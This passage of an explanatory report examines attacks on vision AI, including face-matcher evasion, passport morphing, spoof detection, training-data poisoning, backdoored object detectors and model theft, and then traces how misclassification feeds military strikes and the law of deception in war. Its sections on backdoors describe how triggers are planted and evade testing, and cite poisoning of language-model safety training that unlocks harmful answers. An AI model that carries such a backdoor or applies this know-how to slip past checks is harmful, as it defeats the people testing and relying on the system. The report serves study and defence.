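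The claim about spoof detectors is much weaker. The three detectors accepted 90–95% of the pictures of the laptop screen as live faces even without the reflection. A spoof detector should reject a face on a screen, so these detectors had failed before the attack began. With a strong reflection, they accepted 80–96%, and two of the three became slightly more likely to reject the pictures.

The four studies differ widely in how they tested their attacks:

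| Study | People | Distance | Lighting | Cooperation | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | Not given; walking towards the camera | Room light and daylight | Faced the camera, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees | 2 open matchers |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | Not given | Not given | Held a phone near their faces | 1 commercial camera, 2 online matchers |
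| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | Two distances, not specified | Even | Posed in five positions | 10 open matchers |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Photographs of 100; no live subjects | Up to 91 cm | Bright daylight indoors | Not applicable | 5 matchers, 3 spoof detectors, 4 morph detectors |

### Would a scarf work as well?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that in most situations covering the face would be simpler than their paint and give stronger anonymity. A scarf and a low cap hide much of what a face matcher uses, need no computation, and attract less attention than a striped face or a glowing phone screen turned towards the camera. None of the four studies compared its attack with a scarf or surgical mask on the same people, so the size of the difference is unknown.

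Poor image quality could help or hinder a computed attack. A dark or blurred face scores lower, so a smaller shift may prevent an alert. But blur also removes detail from the pattern. Kaznacheev's team gave the matchers faces measuring 112 × 112 pixels. If a street camera captures a face 40 pixels wide, a patch a quarter as wide as the face is only ten pixels across, and enlarging the picture adds no detail.

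On this evidence, a computed pattern probably gives someone on the street little advantage over an ordinary face covering. It might be more useful where a covering would prompt an officer to step in, or where the system requires the whole face to be visible. That requirement is more typical of access gates than of pavements, and staff at a gate could still ask someone to remove a patch or put down a phone.

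Researchers are starting to test at more realistic distances. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) covers distances from 1 to 100 m, indoors and outdoors, with two types of sensor. It treats ordinary face coverings and spoofing as separate categories, because someone in a scarf may not intend to deceive a camera. The benchmark tests whether software can tell these cases apart, not whether a matcher can still identify the person. It also cites a 2023 competition in which spoof detectors did much worse on surveillance-quality pictures, so a detector that works on a phone may not work on a surveillance camera.

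### How well software detects masks and replays

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes a large independent test of spoof detectors by NIST. NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on nine types of attack, with separate tests for impersonation and evasion. Several developers' software was good at detecting printed photographs, replayed images, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. For some other types of attack, every algorithm had a high error rate.

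These results may overstate how well the software would detect new attacks, because all nine types had already been described publicly and developers could have prepared for them. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) collected 51,281 pictures of attacks using nylon masks, a newer kind, so that researchers could test detectors on an unfamiliar attack. On the other hand, NIST tested only software that works on ordinary pictures. It left out depth cameras, near-infrared light and systems that ask a person to respond, any of which might improve detection at a border gate.

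Detecting a face covering is much less useful for street cameras, because an alarm for every protective mask would mostly flag people who had done nothing wrong and would not identify the wearer.

### One passport for two people

In a morphing attack, someone blends photographs of two people and submits the result with a passport application. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that the passport is genuine, although obtained by fraud, and that both people may be able to travel on it. An officer sees a resemblance to each traveller, and face-matching software may give both of them a score high enough to be accepted.

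Cosine similarity shows why this can work. Suppose that the templates of two people have similarity $s$, and that the morph's template points exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each person is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

If the two people have a similarity of only 0.20, the morph scores $\sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.77$ with both. Even if their templates are at right angles, it scores 0.71. A real morph won't fall exactly halfway between the two templates, but it can be much closer to each person than they are to each other. Raising the threshold would exclude more morphs, but it would also reject more travellers whose passport photographs are old or poor.

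According to a 2026 presentation by Mei Ngan of NIST, reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, leading matchers had become much better over seven years at recognising the same person in two photographs, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all. Ngan hopes that matchers able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs.

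Agencies can add software that looks for morphs. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph for traces of blending. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. By 2025, NIST reported that the best could detect up to 100% at the same false alarm rate, but only if they had trained on examples from the software that made the morph. With unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. The 2020 tests also showed that printing and scanning a photograph, as happens with paper applications, made morph detection much less reliable.

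A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate. It can look for differences in identity as well as traces of blending, so its results depend less on which software made the morph. NIST's 2025 figures for the best of these detectors ranged from 72% to 90%. In her 2026 presentation, Ngan said one leading detector would catch about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs.

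A false alarm rate of 1% can still produce far more false alarms than detected morphs. If 10,000 travellers pass through a gate and ten have morphed passports, the detector catches about seven of them but also flags about 100 genuine travellers, so only one flag in 15 is correct. If just one traveller has a morphed passport, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. NIST's continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, ranks detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would reduce the false alarms to about 30 but miss more morphs.

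No one knows which of these examples is closer to reality. Ngan and Grother say that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and that traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases. They suggest that a passport office could set the threshold so that its staff can review every flagged photograph. At a gate, an agency could offset the extra false alarms by making the face matcher slightly less strict, but this might let more ordinary impostors through. Ngan has also suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged travellers afterwards, which would avoid delays and help agencies learn how common morphs are.

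The most effective defence, according to Ngan, is to stop applicants from submitting manipulated photographs, for example by taking the picture at the passport office. This would not remove morphs from passports already issued, which in many countries are valid for up to ten years.

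## Tampering with training data and stealing models

A morph gets into a passport because the passport office trusts a photograph supplied by someone else. Developers of vision models also rely on pictures from other people, and use far more of them. An opponent who corrupts those pictures may be able to plant a fault in a detector before anyone installs it on a drone. If the opponent can't do that but can copy the finished model, they can use the copy to prepare evasion attacks.

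### Where an opponent can get in

Developers often start with public image collections. Some are spread over many web servers, whose owners may let the domain names expire. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 talk by Will Pearce, who warned that anyone could buy an expired domain and replace the images on it. Developers who still trusted the address would then download the replacements.

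People, often contractors, then label the pictures. A dishonest labeller can plant a fault without altering any pictures. Researchers have done this by choosing something that already appears in some pictures, such as a red car, and changing the labels on those pictures. Other insiders can also do damage. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code.

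Many teams download a trained model and adjust it for their own task rather than train one from scratch. BadNets, the study that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, showed that a planted fault can survive this adjustment. Attackers can also publish a tampered model under a name that resembles a trusted one, or break into the service that hosts the real one. The security firm Wiz found weaknesses at SAP and Hugging Face that let its researchers reach other customers' private models.

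Updating a model with data from the field gives an opponent another chance to tamper with its training. An army that wants its detector to recognise newly striped trucks within a week has to collect and label pictures from a battlefield where the other side decides what the camera sees. Spammers have done something similar to Gmail by gradually shifting what its filter treats as junk, although they did not use a hidden trigger.

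Captured drones are different because they let an opponent study the finished model. Changing one captured copy doesn't affect the others.

### A detector that ignores one marking

Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything will probably show up in testing, but a backdoor affects only inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign model whose training data includes a few extra stop signs that have yellow squares on them and are labelled as speed limit signs. The model learns to read ordinary stop signs correctly and to misread the ones with squares.

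The same thing can happen to a truck detector. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of trucks with a particular marking to the training data and leaves out the boxes around those trucks. During training, the loss rises whenever the model misses an ordinary truck or reports a marked one, so the weights with the lowest loss detect ordinary trucks and ignore marked ones. Months later, a crew that paints the marking on its truck can drive past the detector undetected.

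An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this. Suppose the test set has 5,000 trucks and a clean detector finds 4,750 of them, or 95%. If none has the marking, the backdoored detector can also score 95%. If two of them happen to have it, the score falls to 94.96% at worst. The typical chance variation in a test of this size is much larger:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{5000}} \approx 0.003,$$

or 0.3 percentage points. Adding more ordinary pictures doesn't help. Ten pictures of marked trucks would probably expose the fault, but the tester would have to know which marking to use.

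An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, as IARPA's *TrojAI* explains. IARPA is the research agency of the US intelligence community, and TrojAI was its programme on backdoors, which it also calls Trojans. It gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

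TrojAI's researchers built object detectors with several kinds of backdoor. Some triggers deleted the box around an object, while others added a box, moved one or changed its label. In one picture, the model found every zebra except the one with the trigger on it. The researchers also built image classifiers with triggers that worked only on one type of object, in one position or in one colour, so a tester could try the right shape in the wrong place and see nothing unusual.

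Checking the training pictures by eye may not reveal tampering. The study *Poison Frogs!* showed that an attacker can poison an image classifier with pictures that look normal and have correct labels.

A backdoor trigger can be a plain shape, because training has taught the model to respond to it. This is an advantage over the printed patches that researchers tested on car roofs, whose fine detail blurs when seen from high up. The trigger still has to be visible to the camera, and it may not work every time. In a 2024 competition described by Reese and colleagues, four patch triggers planted in an image classifier worked on 92–98% of pictures. When the trigger was an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork or a chair, it worked on 18–43%.

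### How much data an attacker has to corrupt

Most of the measurements Reese and colleagues collected are for language models or systems built on them. The last column of this table applies the same percentages to a hypothetical detector trained on 50,000 pictures.

| What researchers poisoned | Share corrupted | Result | Same share of 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings used to make a language model safer | About 5% | A trigger that unlocked harmful answers | 2,500 |
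| Training data for a recommendation system built on a language model | 1% | A working backdoor | 500 |
| Preference data for a newer method of safety training | 0.5% | Harmful behaviour | 250 |
| A language model's initial training text | 0.1% | Three of four attacks survived later safety training | 50 |
| The same, but only to make the model useless on command | 0.001% | The attack survived later safety training | Half a picture |

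These percentages can't simply be applied to image detectors. In a trillion words of text, 0.001% is ten million words, which is plenty to learn from, but the last row works out to half a picture, from which a model can't learn anything. The number of corrupted examples may matter more than their share of the training data, and these figures don't separate the two effects. Reese and colleagues also mention success with 0.005% "in other contexts", without naming the type of model.

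Their report gives no minimum for image detectors. It does show that backdoors in detectors are feasible, since the programme's test data included 918 detectors and about half of all its models had backdoors. But the people who made the models controlled the whole training process. They also set aside another 1,119 detectors that were surplus or missed the accuracy requirements, so the final collection doesn't show how often an attempt fails. An outsider who plants pictures in a public collection has much less control, because a developer might never download those pictures or might dilute them with thousands of its own.

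### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. It first aimed to let a buyer check a finished model for backdoors without seeing the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors. The test teams trained 19,264 models, and NIST ran the competing teams' software on models those teams had never seen.

Two methods of detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but becomes less reliable as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes the model fail, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial patch. If one small pattern causes the same error in many pictures, the model may have a backdoor.

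Object detectors were hard to scan because the search had to consider all the possible boxes in each picture, and there are many. Some existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while the programme allowed ten minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN narrowed the search and finished in a few hundred seconds. Its accuracy was about 94% on 594 detectors from two rounds of the competition.

The best trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for those two rounds are AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

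These results look less impressive when backdoors are rare. About half of the tested models had one. If only one purchased model in 100 did, a scanner that was right 94% of the time on both clean and backdoored models would wrongly flag about six clean models for every backdoored one it caught. Only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

Clean models also have weaknesses. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass, and an opponent could exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. Planted triggers are also hard to tell apart from adversarial patches by success rate alone. A computed patch can fool a clean detector more than half the time, and the triggers ODSCAN reconstructed often worked only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also compares the detector's confidence in individual bounding boxes. The distinction may not matter much to a buyer, since either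 kind of weakness is a reason to fix the model, but it matters a great deal to an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier committed sabotage.

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. In one comparison on traffic-sign classifiers, deleting suspicious weights left backdoors working 24% of the time and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. Another method, which corrected the model's internal signals, left backdoors working 7% of the time and kept clean models at 98% accuracy. But its developers had trained it on 288 other sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few owners of a military detector would have a collection like that.

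The scanners may also be less accurate when a backdoor works less reliably. In a later test, four teams' software perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones, but when researchers tried it on less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to chance. In an earlier round with smaller language models, the same change made little difference. Reese and colleagues describe no such test for image detectors. One would be useful, because an attacker with many trucks to hide may accept a backdoor that often fails.

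### Whether anyone has done this

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a military or police vision system in use. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that scans of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. According to DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, no one has demonstrated poisoning or model theft in operational settings.

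Military writers discuss such tampering as a possibility. Singh and Jaiswal (2026), in *Cyber Security Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Counter Drone Systems*, describe a counter-drone system that passes its tests and then labels certain hostile drones as birds. They also warn that a government could force a manufacturer to hide a fault in a system's firmware. They present both as scenarios and cite no case of either.

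The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring. The repository scans covered public models, not classified ones, and used scanners that make mistakes. A military that found a backdoor would have good reasons to keep it quiet. And if an attacker never used the trigger, there would be no failure to investigate. On the other hand, poisoning requires access months or years before the attack, and the trigger may stop working after the next retraining, whereas an attacker can use paint immediately.

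### What inside knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much each kind of inside knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked the simple image classifier mentioned earlier, which was right 73% of the time, with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. For an attacker without the weights, they used a transfer attack computed on a substitute model.

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
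|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither the design nor the data still did 85% as much damage as one who knew everything. With ten classes of pictures, random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so a classifier that is right 18% of the time is little more useful than one that is right 8% of the time. Blurring the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different camera reduced the damage by only another 2 points.

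Stealing the weights added just 2 points for an attacker who already had the data and the design. This limits what the owner gains by replacing a stolen model, for example with a spare. If the new model has the same design and similar training data, the stolen one is still a good substitute to practise attacks on.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their experiment used a small model and a simple set of images, and that results will vary from case to case. They recommend that the Pentagon repeat the experiment on the models it uses.

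Some physical attacks depended much more on inside knowledge, including FlyTrap's strongest umbrella patterns and the radio signal that hid a drone. But a face patch computed on one open matcher worked about as well on another, so how much secrecy helps seems to depend heavily on the attack.

### How far secrecy can protect a model

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect its models' weights and training data above all, partly because each missing piece of information forces the attacker to spend more on collecting pictures, labelling them and training a substitute model. Their experiment measured the damage but not the attacker's costs, so a difference of 10 points may understate what secrecy achieves. Some of that work is still easy for a military opponent, since an army that wants to hide its trucks can photograph them from its own drones.

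An opponent can extract the model from a captured drone only if the model runs on board, not on a distant server that receives the drone's video. A drone that recognises targets by itself has to carry the model, and an attack drone carries it into enemy territory on every mission. Encryption and the tamper-proof hardware that Singh and Jaiswal recommend can make extraction slower or more expensive, but an opponent who recovers many drones can try many times.

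Commercial products are easier to study, because an opponent may be able to buy the same drone or use the same face matcher through an online service. An opponent may not even need technical skill. The theft cases that Reese and colleagues list, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, involve employees or former employees accused of taking code or trade secrets. It would therefore be unwise to approve a system on the assumption that no opponent will ever see inside it. Secrecy is more useful for gaining time, especially if the owner changes the design and data between versions.

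Keeping a model's weights secret also makes backdoors harder to find. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, that the researchers assumed they had access to the weights when they developed their method of analysing them. Gradient-based trigger inversion needs the weights too. If a supplier withholds them, a police force can't run either kind of scan on the software it has bought and has to rely on the supplier or an independent laboratory to do it.

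## What misclassification does in military operations

Whether a backdoor, fresh paint or an ordinary mistake causes a model to fail, the analyst sees a missing or wrong detection box. The consequences depend on who checks the output before someone fires. The best-documented cases show how a wrong label can lead to deaths, though they did not involve deliberate deception.

### How an error reaches a strike

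If a detector misses a missile launcher in drone video, the launcher never appears in the analysts' queue, so no planner proposes a strike and no commander reviews one. Someone may still find the launcher by watching the raw video or using another sensor, but otherwise it may go unnoticed until it fires.

A missed threat can also lead people to stop taking precautions. On 1 March 2026, soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait heard an "all clear", left their bunkers and took off their protective gear. About 20 minutes later, a drone that radar had not detected hit their command post and killed six of them, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The US Army's report said that coalition forces had intercepted most of the Iranian strikes, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*,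 so defences can perform well overall and still miss a deadly drone. Neither account mentions AI or deception.

A false target has to get past more people before anyone fires at it.

| Stage | How someone might catch a missed target | How someone might catch a false target | What removes the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watch the raw video or use another sensor | Look from another angle or with another sensor | Too much video for people to watch |
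| Analysis | Notice that something expected is absent | Reject the box or compare it with other intelligence | Too many alerts |
| Approval | Ask what the search could have missed | Ask for fresh evidence | Pressure to act quickly |
| Strike | Respond when the target moves or fires | Call off the weapon | A lost radio link |

Trust in the machine can weaken every one of these checks. If three people review every false target and each independently catches 80% of them, 0.8% get through. But if the second and third reviewers accept whatever the first one passed on, 20% get through. Adding reviewers therefore helps much less if each one sees little more than the previous person's label.

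Some Ukrainian drones are designed to attack without a final human check, because Russian jamming would cut the link to the operator anyway. Once the operator has marked a target, software finishes the attack without further contact, according to Wilson and Donnelly in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*. If the tracker then switches to a passing car, the operator can't intervene.

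### Fifty targets among 10,000 objects

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. It finds 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.90}{50 \times 0.90 + 9{,}950 \times 0.01} = \frac{45}{144.5} \approx 31\%$$

The detector classifies nearly 99% of the objects correctly, but more than two-thirds of its alerts are false. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a search for rare targets, because a detector that never reported anything would classify 99.5% of the objects correctly.

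Suppose the opponent now adds 100 decoys, and 60% of them fool the detector. That adds 60 false alerts, so the share of alerts that are real falls to 45 / 204.5, or 22%. The next table compares this with the effect of paint that halves the detector's chance of finding a real target.

| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 45 | 99.5 | 31% |
| 100 decoys | 45 | 159.5 | 22% |
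| Paint on the real targets | 22.5 | 99.5 | 18% |
| Both | 22.5 | 159.5 | 12% |

At one minute per alert, the decoys increase the reviewers' work from about 2 hours 25 minutes to 3 hours 25 minutes. If the reviewers have no extra time and take alerts in random order, they will get to only about 32 of the 45 real targets. The decoys thus protect about 13 targets that the detector correctly found. Maurin also hypothesizes that a decoy could use up analysts' attention even if they eventually reject it.

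Decoys do more damage if they also look real to people. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of real targets, 5% of ordinary false alerts and 40% of decoys. Without decoys, about 90% of the approved targets are real. With decoys, reviewers approve 43 real targets, five ordinary false alerts and 24 decoys, so only 60% of the approved targets are real.

Strikes on the 24 decoys waste weapons, but the five ordinary mistakes may hit farm vehicles or houses. If the longer queue makes reviewers careless and they approve 10% of ordinary false alerts, they will make five more such mistakes. Decoys in an empty field can therefore endanger civilians somewhere else. Raising the decision threshold would remove some ordinary false alerts, but a good decoy scores about as high as a real target.

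### How accurate fielded systems are

The newest public accuracy figures for Maven appear to be from 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites them in connection with the war in Iran. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The models may have improved in the two years since, so the figures can't show how well Maven worked in Iran.

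The published figures also leave out the share of alerts that are real, which matters most to a reviewer. If "60%" means that Maven would find 30 of the 50 targets in the example, then 23% of its alerts would be real at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 75% would be real at a rate of 0.1%. The published figures are consistent with either rate.

The same article quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate rather than a test result, but he works with drones in a war. It suggests that ordinary concealment may already cause more misses than any computed pattern.

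### The Patriot losses of 2003

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a standard military example from the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

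The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course.

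Another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile in April and shot it down, killing the pilot. No one had manipulated the system in either case, and Patriot relied on programmed rules about how objects fly, not on a trained vision model. But the same pressures would affect a crew using a newer classifier. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a very low error rate could cause such losses.

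### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Death tolls vary. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is public comes from unnamed officials. According to an official cited by Egypt Independent, investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, but the command wanted to examine the failures further.

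The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that US records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures had shown a fence and a separate entrance since 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.

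Commanders had another chance to catch the error. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that warnings in the targeting system marked some records as out of date, but senior officers set them aside to move faster. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Warnings on that many records may not have helped anyone decide which to check first. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds and about three times the rate for the first 38 days as a whole.

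Bloomberg's sources also blamed excessive trust in software. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both this account and CNN's are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, and commanders ignored warnings from another system.

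AI's role in choosing the school is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the public accounts do not establish that any model selected the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concludes that early speculation about AI was wrong. A UN fact-finding mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation. None of these accounts describes a vision model mislabelling the building or anyone deceiving such a model.

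No inquiry into a strike in 2025 or 2026 appears to have publicly attributed an error to AI perception. That may be partly because militaries publish so little, but the Minab strike still can't be used as evidence that image recognition failed.

### What the law requires of the user

The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Forces may attack only combatants and military objectives (distinction). They must do everything feasible to verify targets and limit harm to civilians (precaution), and they may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality).

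The UN mission applied these rules to Minab. According to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), the mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case, and the US government rejects the findings. If the mission is right, a wrong label is a poor excuse when better information was available, and the same reasoning would apply to a wrong bounding box from an object detector.

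These duties still apply when an opponent deceives the system. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), the fullest legal treatment of countermeasures against military AI, argues that an army must keep monitoring its systems, step in when they endanger civilians and make them harder to fool. An army that releases weapons with badly poisoned AI could itself be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. But Kwik limits the duty to manipulation that the army could foresee and identify, because even a careful user would miss some backdoors.

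### Ruses and perfidy

The law allows armies to deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false signals, so striped trucks and inflatable aircraft are generally legal. It prohibits perfidy, which exploits the protection that the law gives to others, for example when soldiers pretend to be civilians to attack. Misusing the red cross emblem is also illegal.

A pattern that makes soldiers invisible to a detector is much like camouflage. A pattern that makes the detector label them "civilian" or "medical staff" is harder to classify legally. Kwik prefers the view that perfidy requires deceiving a human, since a machine only executes its programming. On that view, the pattern might be perfidious if an operator cancels a strike because of the label, but not if software cancels it automatically. The soldiers may not know whether an operator or software would make that decision,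 or which label the detector gives them.

One practical argument against Kwik's view is that it could leave real civilians less protected. Some weapons could hold fire when they detect civilians, but if opponents are free to make the software mistake them for civilians, the weapons' owner has a reason to remove that restraint. Kwik also considers a manipulation that makes a detector report dozens of nonexistent civilians around a military compound. His first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because it doesn't endanger any actual civilians, but he accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

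### Who is the attacker?

Only the attacker has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so it matters who counts as the attacker. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Placing a sticker isn't violent, but many lawyers now count an action as an attack if its foreseeable effects are violent. Kwik applies this test to the deceiver's aims.

| What the deceiver wants | Is the deceiver the attacker? |
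|---|---|
| The weapon to hit its owner's forces | Yes |
| The weapon to hit civilians | Yes, and possibly guilty of a war crime |
| The weapon to waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if death, injury or damage is foreseeable |
| The model to become less accurate | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |
| The weapon to miss the deceiver's own forces | Usually not, unless harming the enemy's military capacity also counts as an attack |

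The timing of the manipulation also affects who counts as the attacker. Someone who poisons training data may not know where the model will be used months later, so the harm may be too remote to make them the attacker. A backdoor gives them much more control, because they can choose when and where to show the trigger.

Kwik thinks that someone who manipulates an enemy weapon, foreseeing that it will strike indiscriminately, should take on the attacker's duties, because the weapon's owner may have no way to notice the manipulation in time. Under the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding set of rules drafted by experts, the person takes on those duties only if they intend the indiscriminate strikes. Someone who merely foresees them may breach a general duty to protect civilians, but the weapon's owner remains the attacker.

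William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, replied in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that someone who takes full control of a weapon and uses it against its owner becomes the attacker. If someone only deflects the weapon without choosing another target, the violence still comes from whoever fired it. He finds the cases in between hard to classify and calls his thoughts preliminary. Little other work addresses these cases. Kwik, in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, notes that many states have warned that military AI must withstand countermeasures, but few people have examined how the rules on precautions and perfidy apply.

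### A bus that a detector labels as a truck

Suppose an army puts printed patterns on the roofs of city buses in a town it holds. People still see buses, but an enemy drone's detector labels the buses military trucks. The drone hits one and kills the passengers.

If the army wanted the passengers to die, perhaps to turn public opinion against its enemy, it has attacked civilians. Under both Kwik's test and the *Oslo Manual*, the army is responsible as the attacker.

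Suppose instead that the army only wanted to draw fire away from its own trucks. Britain did something similar in the Second World War, when it sent Germany false intelligence reports that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Under Kwik's test, the army is still the attacker, because it could foresee the deaths. It would have had to show that the expected deaths were not excessive and that it had done what it could to reduce them, which would be very difficult with patterns on buses in service. The manual could lead to the same answer, because it also shifts responsibility to anyone who knowingly directs a weapon at a category of targets they have chosen, and the army chose the buses. The army's conduct also goes beyond the simple deflection that Boothby describes.

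None of this automatically excuses the drone's owner. If an operator could see a bus on the screen but approved the strike because the detector had labelled it a truck, the owner failed to verify the target. If the drone had already lost its link, the owner's responsibility depends on whether they should have sent it to a road with buses on it. The first such attack might be unforeseeable, but using the same detector again after it had led to a strike on a bus would be much harder to defend.

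A realistic dummy missile launcher next to a school can fool the human reviewer as well as the model, so the drone's owner might take every feasible precaution and still strike it. The deceiver's own duty to keep civilians away from the dangers of attack then matters more, as does where it places its decoys.

Investigators would also need to prove what the deceiver knew. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technique, since someone who triggers a backdoor beside a crowd probably intended the result. But usually only the drone's owner has the video, the detector's scores and the model, and the owner has a reason to blame the enemy. Unless the owner has kept those records and lets others examine them, an outsider may be unable to tell an error caused by a printed pattern from an ordinary one.

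## What misclassification does in policing

When US police arrest the wrong person after a face match, that person can sue, and the court papers show what officers checked and skipped. Wrongful arrests are therefore better documented than mistaken military strikes. No evidence has emerged that anyone tried to fool the software in these cases, so they count as ordinary errors. But officers can't tell from a match how it arose, and they would probably handle a deliberately caused false match the same way.

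### From an alert to an arrest

| System | What officers receive | Who can catch a false alarm | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition | An alert while the person is still nearby | The operator, then the officer who approaches the person | Questions, a search or an arrest within minutes |
| Search of stored photographs | A possible name for someone in a picture | The detective, the prosecutor and the judge who approves a warrant | An arrest weeks later, possibly in another state |
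| Plate reader | A plate number that matches a list | An officer who compares the car with the camera's picture and the list | A traffic stop |
| Weapon detector | A picture of someone who may have a gun | Security staff, then police | Armed officers arrive |

Officers who respond to a live alert can ask the person who they are. If a detective searches stored photographs and doesn't look for other evidence, a mistake may go unnoticed until the wrong person has been arrested and points it out.

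Even a correct alert doesn't always justify an arrest. The man Reuters saw officers question and release in London had triggered an alert about court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* cites research suggesting that live face recognition also changes whom officers find suspicious, which would weaken their check on the system's alerts.

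### Ten wanted people in a crowd

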